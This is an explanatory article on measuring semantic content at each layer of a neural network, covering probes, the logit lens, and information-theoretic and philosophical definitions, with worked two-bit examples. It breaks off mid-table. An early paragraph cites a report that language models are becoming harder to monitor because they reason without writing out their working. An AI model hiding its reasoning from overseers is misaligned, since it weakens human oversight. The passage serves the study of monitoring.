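# Measuring Semantic Content at Each Layer of a Deep Neural Network

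## What is being measured, and why accuracy does not show it

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a series of computing steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. Measuring a layer's semantic content means quantifying how much information those numbers carry about what the input means (that the photograph has a lion in it, or that the sentence is a complaint), rather than about surface properties such as which pixels are dark or which words occur. Researchers measure every layer in turn, often to find the depth at which a meaningful representation first appears. They usually score a network by its accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly, but accuracy depends only on the final answer, so it does not show what information each layer held along the way.

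This matters for checking AI systems because overseers rely partly on the working that a language model writes out before it answers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Reasoning that a model does not write down still happens in its layers, so anyone who wants to examine it has to look there.

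### Layers and representations

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, receives a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 points with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and typically passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so only the numbers flowing through the network change from picture to picture. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and the vector of all its activations for one input is the layer's representation of that input. Layer 0 is the input itself, and higher-numbered layers are deeper.

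*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) follows the same inputs through a network and collects one table per layer, with a row for each input and a column for each activation. Most measures of content start from tables like these. Some compare a layer's table with a list of labels, such as "lion" or "no lion", and others compare it with another layer's table.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors, called embeddings, make up layer 0. Every later layer updates each token's vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens' vectors, so there is still exactly one vector per token at each layer. A ten-token sentence in a model with 16 layers yields 17 sets of ten vectors, including the embeddings. Representing the whole sentence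 at layer 9 therefore requires a choice, such as taking the last token's vector, from which the model computes its next word, or pooling all ten vectors into one, as Jiang and colleagues do.

Networks have different numbers of layers, so researchers often compare them by relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 14 of 16 and layer 24 of 28 have similar relative depths, about 0.88 and 0.86. Jiang and colleagues used a scale of this kind to compare 31 models. They traced the path of each model's representations from layer to layer and looked for its sharpest bend. On average, the bend came at 0.78 in general language models. In embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search and comparison, it came at 0.56 for encoders, where every token can draw on the whole text, and at 0.89 for decoders, where a token can draw only on what precedes it.

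### What accuracy leaves open

Two networks can give the same answers and have little in common internally. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small example in which two networks learned the outline of an ellipse, each with an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden neuron defines a line in the plane and responds according to which side of the line a point falls on. Neurons with the same number in the two networks had lines at different angles and in different places. Part of that difference could come from the numbering alone, since the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

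Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a much stronger result for networks simple enough to solve exactly. Their network has two sets of weights and no nonlinear function. An input x becomes the hidden representation h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation from h to Qh, but Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in the output, so every answer stays the same. For a hidden layer that is wide enough, they also describe all the weights that reach the lowest possible error on a task, and these weights allow almost any hidden representation. For a task in which the network had to place items in a hierarchy, they chose a solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

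The output weights recover the answer from that hidden layer in every one of these solutions, including the elephant. The solutions differ in which items lie close together and in how much irrelevant detail of the input survives. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that two networks that share a task need only preserve the answer and may differ in what other information they discard.

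Braun and colleagues limited this freedom by requiring the smallest possible weights, or weights that tolerate random disturbance. Under either requirement, the training data alone determined the pattern of similarities between items. Requiring low error on new inputs did not determine the pattern, so a good test score does not show which kind of solution a network has found. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) raises the possibility that trained networks often split one concept into separate mechanisms for different contexts when a single mechanism would have been enough.

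Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, when a network answers wrongly even though an inner layer held the right answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 16 layers, how many times the word "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. It answered 8 every time. Venkatesh used probes to find out whether the correct count existed anywhere inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a layer's representation while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

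Venkatesh's probes predicted the number of repeats from the last token's vector. They were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. R² was above 0.99 from layer 1 onwards, including at layer 14, where one component of the network writes in the incorrect 8. At layer 0 it was −0.17. The last token is the same in every prompt, so its starting vector carries no information about the number of repeats. Guessing the number for each of the thirteen prompts from the average of the other twelve gives the same score.

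Thirteen prompts is a small sample. A longer list also makes a longer prompt, so the probe may have detected prompt length rather than the number of apples. When Venkatesh switched off the suspect component at layer 14, some of the wrong answers changed but none became right. This evidence doesn't show that the count is absent from the network, but it is much less clear whether the model would ever have used it.

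Other experiments also show that a model can encode the right answer but give a wrong one. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick one value out of about fifty. When it picked wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time. Image classifiers can also encode the correct class of a picture they mislabel.

### About what, readable by whom, and first in what sense

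Venkatesh's finding that the count is present from layer 1 depends on three decisions, as does any other measurement of what a layer holds.

A researcher has to choose a property before a layer can be scored. Alain and Bengio leave a blank for it in their probing question, which asks whether there is any information about factor "____" in this part of the model. The choice also determines whether the measurement concerns meaning at all, because a surface property that correlates with the meaning can produce a high score by itself. For example, when prompts with more apples are also longer, a layer can score highly on the number of apples by encoding only the prompt's length.

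The measurement also needs a stated reader, meaning the method used to extract content from a layer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, put 500 factual questions to each of eight language models and collected the failures, where the model did not rank the first token of the right answer first. They searched for that token at relative depths between 0.4 and 0.9, and counted it as readable if it outscored up to eight other answers of the same type. The logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to an earlier layer, found the right token in 23 to 42% of the failures, depending on the model. A trained probe found it in 27 to 31%, and a control probe with randomised labels in 10 to 15%. The logit lens, the trained probe and a corrected version of the lens all agreed on only 10 to 16% of the failures, so although the overall rates are fairly similar, the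 readers largely succeed on different questions.

The "first" layer at which a property is present also needs a definition. Venkatesh's probe can recover Llama's count at layer 1. With the logit lens, the top-ranked token is not a number until layer 13, at a relative depth of 0.81, and at layer 14 the incorrect answer 8 moves into first place. The threshold matters even when the method stays the same. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, another model Venkatesh tested, the probe's R² is between roughly 0.70 and 0.90 over layers 1 to 8 and rises above 0.96 only later. A researcher using a threshold of 0.7 would therefore name roughly layer 1, while a threshold of 0.95 would give a layer after the eighth.

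### Information in bits

The most generous reader imaginable can carry out any computation on the numbers in front of it. Information theory measures what such a reader could learn. It starts from entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about X that disappears, on average, once Y is known:

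I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a display shows the result but is wrong one time in four. Before anyone looks at the display, the uncertainty about the coin, or its entropy, is 1 bit. If the display shows heads, the chances are 3/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so the remaining entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. The same is true if it shows tails. The mutual information between coin and display is therefore about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. Someone who trusts the display will be right 75% of the time, even though it removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty.

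Mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture that may contain a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information, and the image file contains the answer, but a person could not readily find it in a hexadecimal printout of the file. A linear probe has a very limited ability to extract information, since it can only compute weighted sums of the activations. On ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 99% of the pictures at the input, 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The pixels already contained all the information available to the last block, but the blocks made it easier for a linear probe to extract.

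### A two-bit example

A network with two inputs is small enough that most measures of content can be worked out by hand. The inputs, a and b, are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The correct answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function called exclusive or (XOR).

The hidden layer has two units, and both add up the bits. The AND unit outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5, which happens only when both bits are 1. The OR unit outputs 1 if the sum is above 0.5, so a single 1 is enough. The output unit subtracts the AND value from the OR value.

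| Input (a, b) | Hidden layer (a AND b, a OR b) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Layer 0 is the pair (a, b), layer 1 is the hidden pair and layer 2 is the output. Each row has a probability of 1/4. The network is right on all four inputs, but its hidden layer maps both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 1), so layers 1 and 2 do not show which of the two bits was 1.

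Another network could reach the same perfect accuracy by computing "a and not b" and "b and not a" and adding the two. Its hidden layer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0), but maps both (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0). The AND and OR units distinguish those last two inputs.

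## What semantic information is: the main definitions

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, deliberately defined mutual information without reference to meaning. His problem was how to reproduce a message accurately at the far end of a channel, and he wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem" (quoted in Wheeler and Natarajan, 2022, *Engineering Semantic Communication*).

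Accurate transmission is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful communication. In an example from Shao, Cao and Gündüz (2022), *A Theory of Semantic Communication*, Bob tells Ted that Carol does not like carrots, and Ted tells Alice that Carol dislikes carrots. The transmission failed by Shannon's standard because the words changed, but Alice has learned what Bob meant. Communication can also fail when the words arrive intact, as when a farmer says that the apple looks good and a grandchild thinks of a phone. A measure of a layer's semantic content should therefore increase when the layer separates the fruit from the phone, but not when it separates "dislikes" from "does not like", whereas Shannon's measure treats both distinctions the same way.

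### Ruling out possibilities

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) responded by defining a statement's content as the set of possible states of the world that it rules out. They illustrated this with a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. The census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The statement that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman fits 4 of them and rules out the other 60.

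To turn this set into a number, they give every possible state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability p(m) of a statement m is the total weight of the states in which m is true. They then define two measures:

cont(m) = 1 − p(m)

inf(m) = −log₂ p(m)

When the weights are equal, cont is the share of possible states that m rules out, and inf expresses that share in bits.

In the two-bit network, the possible states are the four inputs, each with a weight of 1/4. A hidden state amounts to the statement that the input is one of those that produce it. The hidden state (0, 0) occurs only for the input (0, 0), so it rules out the other three inputs. Its cont is 3/4 and its inf is 2 bits. The hidden state (1, 1) has the same cont and inf. The hidden state (0, 1) fits two inputs and rules out the other two, so its cont is 1/2 and its inf is 1 bit.

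The formula for inf looks like Shannon's, but p is a logical probability. It comes from the list of possible states and their weights, whereas Shannon's probabilities reflect how often each message occurs. Suppose the coins are biased, so that each comes up 1 with probability 0.9. The hidden state (1, 1) then occurs 81% of the time, so observing it provides only 0.3 bits of Shannon information. With equal logical weights, its inf is still 2 bits because it rules out the same three inputs.

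Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because they add up under different conditions. In the hidden state (0, 1), the AND unit's 0 rules out the input (1, 1), and the OR unit's 1 rules out (0, 0). Each unit has a cont of 1/4, and because the units rule out different inputs, these values add up to the whole state's cont of 1/2. The inf values do not add up, since each unit alone has 0.415 bits but the pair has 1 bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe a more extreme case with 64 possibilities, in which two statements of 1 bit each have 6 bits together.

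For independent statements, such as "a is 1" and "b is 1", inf adds up, with 1 bit for each statement and 2 bits for both. The first statement has a cont of 1/2, but the second adds only 1/4 because both rule out the input (0, 0). Adding up the scores of a layer's individual units can therefore give the wrong total with either measure.

Both measures describe what an ideal reader who sees every logical consequence at once would learn. Such a reader learns nothing from "17 × 19 = 323", so Carnap and Bar-Hillel assign it zero information. In a network, the same assumption means that content about the input can never grow with depth, because each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer. For the input (0, 0), layers 0 and 1 each rule out the other three inputs, but the output of 0 rules out only two. Neither measure reflects the fact that the output makes the answer explicit.

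The scores also depend on which possibilities a researcher lists. Almost every photograph produces its own activations in an image classifier, so if the list contained all photographs, nearly every layer would rule out nearly all of them. Researchers who apply logical content to real layers therefore choose a short list of propositions. Saz, Xiong and Fekri (2024), in *On The Theory of Semantic Information and Communication for Logical Inference*, propose multiplying cont by the number of kinds of individual that a language can describe, to make scores comparable between languages. That number is 16 for a language with one basic relation and 65,536 for a language with two, so a statement that rules out half the possibilities would score 8 in the first language and 32,768 in the second. If someone scored layers this way, the choice of vocabulary would affect the scores far more than any difference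 between the layers.

### Truth and certainty

No input to the two-bit network produces the hidden state (1, 0), with AND at 1 and OR at 0. This state rules out all four inputs, so its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. It is the network's equivalent of a contradiction, and a researcher could easily put a layer into it by altering activations by hand. In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, every contradiction gets the highest possible score. They remarked that a contradiction is "too informative to be true", and they accepted this result because they did not require information to be true.

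The philosopher Luciano Floridi took the result as a sign that the theory had gone wrong. Floridi's remedy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, is to count only true statements as semantic information. How informative a statement is, written ι, then depends on its distance Θ from the situation it describes:

ι = 1 − Θ²

An exact description has Θ = 0 and scores 1. A statement that is true in every case has Θ = 1, and a contradiction has Θ = −1, so both score 0. A true but vague statement with Θ = 0.5 scores 0.75.

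Floridi's requirement that semantic information be true excludes some useful statements. Suppose that exactly 200 people will attend an event. "There will be 201 people" is false, so it is not semantic information in Floridi's sense, but a caterer would learn more from it than from the true statement "there will be between 100 and 200 people." Floridi deals with such cases by distinguishing semantic information from informativeness, which false statements can have. Other philosophers measure how close a statement is to the truth, so that a nearly true statement still counts.

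Networks often make errors, so a measure of semantic information has to account for them. Suppose a photograph of a tiger produces activity typical of lions. Under Floridi's rule, the layer has no information that the picture shows a lion. To apply the rule, a researcher needs the correct label for every picture and an independent way to decide what the activity stands for. The researcher can't define the activity's content as just the set of inputs that produce it, because the actual input always belongs to that set and the layer could never be wrong.

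Fred Dretske, another philosopher, set an even stricter standard in 1981. In the version given in The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. The signal has to make the fact certain, and the fact must not have been certain before. This definition was meant to support a theory of knowledge, which Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, characterises as belief that information has produced.

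The hidden state (0, 1) carries the information that the two bits differ, because they differ every time it occurs. It does not carry the information that a is 1, because a is 1 in only half of those cases. But it does carry that information for a reader who already knows that b is 0.

A noisy signal carries much less information by this standard, which requires a probability of 1, than by Shannon's. The unreliable coin display provides 0.19 bits, but it never carries the information that the coin landed heads. A layer whose activity made "lion" 99% probable would not carry the information "lion" either. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called the requirement a mistake, though probably not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. But with a lower threshold, such as 0.95, a signal could carry each of two independent facts without carrying both together, since their joint probability would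 be only about 0.90. Most measurements on trained networks report degrees of accuracy or uncertainty, so this problem applies to them.

### Information that a system needs

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs to keep existing. A system can have a great deal of accurate information that doesn't meet this definition. To test which information does, they scramble some of the correlations between the system and its environment, let both run for a set time, and use a viability function to score how well the system has maintained itself by the end. Their main viability function is the negative of the system's entropy, which is high when the system stays within a small range of states.

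To scramble the correlations, they merge some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information that leaves viability unchanged:

S = min I(X; φ(Y)), with viability as before,

where X is the system at the start, Y is the environment and φ is the rule for merging states.

In their example, a simulated agent starts in the middle of five locations, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It can eat food up to one location away, so it makes no difference whether the food is in location 2, 3 or 4. Merging those three locations leaves about 1.37 bits, which is the semantic information. The remaining 0.95 bits have no effect on the agent's survival.

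*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) describes a similar pattern in a later simulation of a forager with a noisy sensor. Correlations above a certain threshold could disappear without reducing the forager's expected lifetime.

Most neural networks do nothing to keep themselves in existence, so we need a criterion other than survival, and accuracy is the obvious candidate. The hidden layer of the two-bit network has 1.5 bits of information about the input on average, because half the inputs produce a state that gives 2 bits and half produce a state that gives 1 bit. If we merge the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so that either one puts the hidden layer into (0, 0) or (1, 1) at random, the output is still 0 for both and the network still gets everything right, but only 1 bit is left. Any further merging would cause mistakes, so the hidden layer has 1 bit of semantic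 information out of 1.5. The same calculation gives 1 bit out of 2 at layer 0 and 1 bit out of 1 at the output. By this measure, the amount of semantic information is the same at every layer, but its share of the total rises from a half to two thirds and then to one.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise definitions that depend on a goal assigned from outside, because the resulting information is meaningful to the scientist and not to the system. They acknowledge that a scientist also has to choose the viability function, but argue that viability applies to any physical system and that a system must continue to exist to achieve almost any goal. This argument helps little with an image classifier, which keeps running however badly it performs.

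Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, proposes a measure that does not depend on goals, and mentions neural networks as systems that may have no close connection to viability. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probability distributions of a system's final states with and without scrambling, divided by the number of bits scrambled. The divergence is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap.

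Suppose the two-bit network receives (0, 0), but we replace its hidden state with one drawn at random from the usual distribution of hidden states. The output, which would certainly have been 0, is now equally likely to be 0 or 1. The divergence between the two output distributions is 0.31 bits, and dividing it by the 1.5 bits scrambled gives 0.21.

This score measures the hidden layer's effect on the output, not what the layer's activity is about. Scrambling anything that affects the output would raise the score, even if the thing scrambled had no connection with the input. A measure of causal influence like Bartlett's must therefore also be linked to some property of the input to count as a measure of meaning.

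### Information, use and error

Philosophers of cognitive science have proposed such a link in their accounts of representation. Machine learning researchers call any vector of activations a representation, but these philosophers use the word more strictly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites the complaint that if every causal step between input and output is a representation, calling something a representation no longer explains anything.

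Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* applies three widely accepted philosophical criteria for representation to neural networks. A layer divides a network into an upstream part, which produces the layer's activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. For the activations to represent a property of the input, they have to carry information about it, and the network has to use that information to perform its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, rather than as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

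Nicholas Shea's "varitel semantics" (2018) includes a version of all three. It counts a part of a system as representing something when a correlation between the two helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised. Training can therefore largely fill the role that survival has in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account, because it gives a network a task that comes from the network's own history. It may still be unclear which task that is. Harding points out that language models are first trained on text and then tuned further, with a separate objective at each stage.

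The first two criteria give different results for the two-bit network. The hidden layer has half a bit of information about a, because (0, 0) occurs only when a is 0, (1, 1) occurs only when a is 1, and (0, 1) can occur with either value. The output unit does not use this information. It produces 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a researcher could swap those two states without changing any output. The hidden layer therefore carries information about a without representing it. The network does use the hidden layer's information about whether the two bits differ.

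Suppose a fault puts the hidden layer into (0, 1) when the input is (1, 1). The output is 1, as if the bits differed. Harding would count this as misrepresentation, because the downstream part processes the input as though it had a property it lacks. The hidden state's content depends on how the rest of the network responds to it, so the state can misrepresent the input that produced it.

Many explanations of errors in language models assume that a model's activations can represent something incorrectly. One of Harding's examples is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation works only if some of the model's activations represent parts of speech and can do so incorrectly.

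A probe alone tests only whether the information is present. Venkatesh's probes of Llama, for example, address only the criterion of information. Testing the criteria of use and misrepresentation requires interventions, in which a researcher changes the activations during a run and observes the effect on the output.

Yetman proposes different conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. These conditions don't mention error or require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who follows a map of Toronto with the compass directions reversed will reliably get lost, but Yetman argues that they still have a map. By the same reasoning, a layer could represent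 the right answer even if later layers consistently turned it into a wrong one.

### Whether text alone can provide meaning

For a language model, the input is text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
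2. Training on text alone gives a model access only to form.
3. Form alone is not enough to work out how it relates to anything outside language.

Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning from its training. If that is right, its layers contain no meaning to measure, and a probe for "lion" can detect only patterns in how people use the word.

They illustrate the argument with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk well enough. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered bears or sticks, so it cannot work out a useful reply.

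Current language models can answer requests like this, which weakens the example as a prediction about what they can do. Their success does not refute the premises, because a model trained on enough text about bears and sticks could reply well whether or not its words relate to anything outside the text.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) reject the first premise. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. People understand many words that don't refer to any object, so meaning can't consist only of reference. Text also reflects relations between concepts. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) describes the distributional hypothesis from linguistics, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A transformer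 gives "play" different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that knowing a model's training data and objective is not enough to determine whether it has meanings. Researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, so measurements of layers are central to the question.

The relations among the two-bit network's states are enough to determine "different", as Piantadosi and Hill would expect, but they leave "heads" open, as Bender and Koller would expect. If 1 stands for heads, the hidden state (1, 1) occurs when both coins land heads, and an output of 1 means that the coins landed differently. If 1 stands for tails instead, every number in the network stays the same and an output of 1 still means that the coins landed differently, but (1, 1) now occurs when both coins land tails. A language has far more relations than this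 network, so it has fewer ways to swap labels without changing those relations, but it is not clear that relations alone could ever rule out every swap.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that reference matters but question the claim that text lacks it. People today can refer to Aristotle because their use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to him. Models learn from text written by people in such chains, so their words may refer in the same way. If so, measuring activations could not show what a word refers to, because two models with identical activations could differ in where their words came from.

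Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argue that tuning a model on human feedback after its initial training can help connect its internal states to the world. But Schüle thinks such tuning leaves a model's core semantic abilities largely unchanged, because earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it.

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to models that learn from form alone, so it does not cover an image classifier such as ResNet-50, which learns from photographs, or a language model that also trains on pictures. Yetman leaves open whether models that learn only from text represent features of the wider world or merely features of text. In either case, a probe can find that a layer separates sentences about lions from sentences about tigers, but deciding whether that difference concerns the animals or only the sentences requires a theory of meaning.

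## Logical content: the propositions a layer can decide

Carnap and Bar-Hillel measure content relative to a list of possibilities. For a network that classifies its inputs, the possible answers are a natural list. *Logical Information Cells I* (Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud, 2021) defines a layer's semantic information as the set of propositions about the answer that the layer's activity proves or disproves.

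They tested this on very small networks. The first imitates neurons that control movement in monkeys. Each input is a movement in some direction, made by the eye alone (E), the hand alone (H) or both together (EH). Layer 0 has 55 neurons, which the paper calls cells. Each cell responds most strongly to a preferred direction, which can differ between E, H and EH. From the 55 cells' responses, the network must identify the direction and the condition.

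### From saturated cells to a theory

A hidden cell's activity lies between −1 and 1. Belfiore and colleagues plot it against the direction of movement, once for each condition. If a cell stays close to −1 for every direction when the hand moves alone (H), the cell is saturated for H, and H implies negative activity. Positive activity therefore rules out H, so the condition must be E or EH.

They give four examples from the last hidden layer of a network with two hidden layers:

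| Cell | Saturated for | Negative activity implies | Positive activity implies | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | H (negative) | nothing | E or EH | 1/4 |
| 3 | E and EH (positive) | H | nothing | 1/2 |
| 5 | E (positive), H (negative) | H or EH | E or EH | 1/2 |
| 21 | H (positive), E and EH (negative) | E or EH | H | 3/4 |

Each input makes some cells positive and others negative, and every sign brings its own implication. Belfiore and colleagues treat these implications as the axioms of a small theory and ask what follows from them. Take three cells that are each saturated for two conditions with opposite signs, like cell 5:

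| Cell | Positive activity implies | Negative activity implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | E or H | E or EH |
| II | E or EH | H or EH |
| III | E or H | H or EH |

If the eye moves alone (E), cells II and III must both be positive, because a negative value in either would rule out E. Their positive values imply "E or EH" and "E or H", which together leave only E. Cell I may have either sign. The same reasoning works for H and EH, and the trained layer contained cells of all three types.

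Some patterns are contradictory. For example, if cells I and II are positive and cell III is negative, every condition is ruled out. Belfiore and colleagues report that real inputs never produced a contradiction and call this a fundamental experimental fact. But they derived the implications from the network's responses to those same inputs, so the true condition must satisfy all of them. Contradictions could arise only with new inputs, or if some implications had exceptions.

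### Scoring a cell and a layer

A cell scores 1/2 for each assertion that names one condition and 1/4 for each that names two. Cell 1 has one assertion, which names two conditions, so it scores 1/4. Cell 3 scores 1/2 for "H", cell 5 scores 1/4 + 1/4, and cell 21 scores 1/2 + 1/4. Naming one of the three conditions excludes two, and naming two excludes one, so each exclusion is worth 1/4. If the three conditions have equal weight, each exclusion adds 1/3 to Carnap and Bar-Hillel's cont, so a cell's score is three quarters of the total cont of its two signs.

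The score does not account for how often each sign occurs. Cells 3 and 5 both get 1/2, but cell 5 rules out a condition on every input, while cell 3 is informative only for some hand movements.

A layer's score is the worst case over all the patterns of activity that actually occur:

layer score = min (wanted propositions that the pattern decides ÷ all wanted propositions)

Six propositions name one or two of the three conditions. A pattern that establishes E decides all six. A pattern that establishes only "E or EH" decides two, because it proves "E or EH" and disproves H. A layer in which that pattern occurs can score at most 1/3.

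The result depends heavily on which propositions an individual cell may imply. In the two-bit network, suppose the wanted proposition is that the bits differ. The layer scores under three vocabularies are:

| What the propositions may describe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only whether the bits differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| How many bits are 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The value of each bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

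For the hidden state (0, 1), the AND unit is 0 and the OR unit is 1. Each of these values can occur whether or not the bits differ, so with the first vocabulary neither unit implies anything. With the second, the AND unit's 0 implies that at most one bit is 1, and the OR unit's 1 implies that at least one is. Together they imply that exactly one bit is 1, so the bits differ. In the same network, the first layer that can decide whether the bits differ is therefore layer 2 with the first vocabulary, layer 1 with the second, and layer 0 (the input) with the third.

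### The eye and hand experiment

Belfiore and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer (50 cells), two (50 and 25, or 50 and 50) and three (50, 25 and 25). A table in the paper lists the three-layer network as 55, 50 and 25, but the paper's count of its weights fits 50, 25 and 25. The table here classifies the cells in each network's last hidden layer. The averages are calculated from the paper's counts, with a score of 0 for any cell the paper leaves out.

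| Type of cell | One hidden layer | Two | Three | Two, widened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturated for all three conditions, not all with the same sign | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Saturated for two, opposite signs | 0 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Saturated for two, same sign | 35 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Saturated for one | 5 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| Uninformative or unclear | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Left out of the paper's counts | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
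| Average cell score | 0.375 | 0.40 | at least 0.43 | at least 0.36 |

The 35 cells in the first column work like cell 3. Each can identify a single condition, but only for part of the circle of directions. Belfiore and colleagues checked the plots and found that these parts together cover the circle, so for every input at least one cell identifies the condition.

This is a problem for their claim that the logical score grows with depth. If every input's condition can be deduced from the single hidden layer, that layer already has the maximum score of 1, so further layers can't score higher. The average cell score does rise, but only slightly.

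The number of cells a deduction needs changes more clearly. In the network with three hidden layers, three cells like cell 21, one for each condition, are enough to deduce any direction. If each cell is positive for its own condition, the pattern for E is positive, negative, negative. Belfiore and colleagues acknowledge that a finer measure should account for the number of cells a proof needs and the proof's length.

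Widening a layer had the opposite effect to adding one. More than half of the cells in the widened layer could exclude only one condition, and its three cells with opposite signs did not include all the types needed for a deduction. A shortage of weights can't explain this, because the widened network had 5,450 weights and the one with three hidden layers had 4,725. Belfiore and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training examples, but the widened network still succeeded at its task.

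They also changed how the network's output encoded the conditions. In the main experiment, two output cells represent the conditions as the corners of an equilateral triangle, so all three are equally far apart. In the alternative, a single output cell represents E as −1, H as 0 and EH as 1. The network still classified very well, including on H. But with either one or two hidden layers, no cell in the last hidden layer identified H, and even all the cells together were not enough to deduce it. The network must therefore have used information that the logical analysis missed, perhaps in the exact sizes of the activities, so a low logical score does not show that a layer lacks the answer.

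### The coloured bars

The second set of experiments uses a red bar and a green bar on a line or a circle. The red bar is about 5 units long and the green one about 3, in a space of 18. The network has to classify each picture as one of three cases:

- disjoint: no point is both red and green
- inclusion: every green point is also red
- partial overlap: some point is both red and green, and some point is green but not red.

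Belfiore and colleagues chose this task because its answers involve "every" and "some", unlike those in the first experiment. Each colour has 55 input cells, and the hidden layers have 55, 50 and 25 cells.

On the circle, a network with two hidden layers used something like Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves. In the first hidden layer, a cell's activity rose and fell smoothly as one of the bars moved around the circle. In the second, it depended on the distance between the bars, which is all that the answer depends on. With a third hidden layer, the waves gave way to cells that were almost always close to −1 or 1. The paper gives these counts:

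| Network | Hidden layer | Disjoint | Inclusion | Partial overlap | Waves | Unclear |
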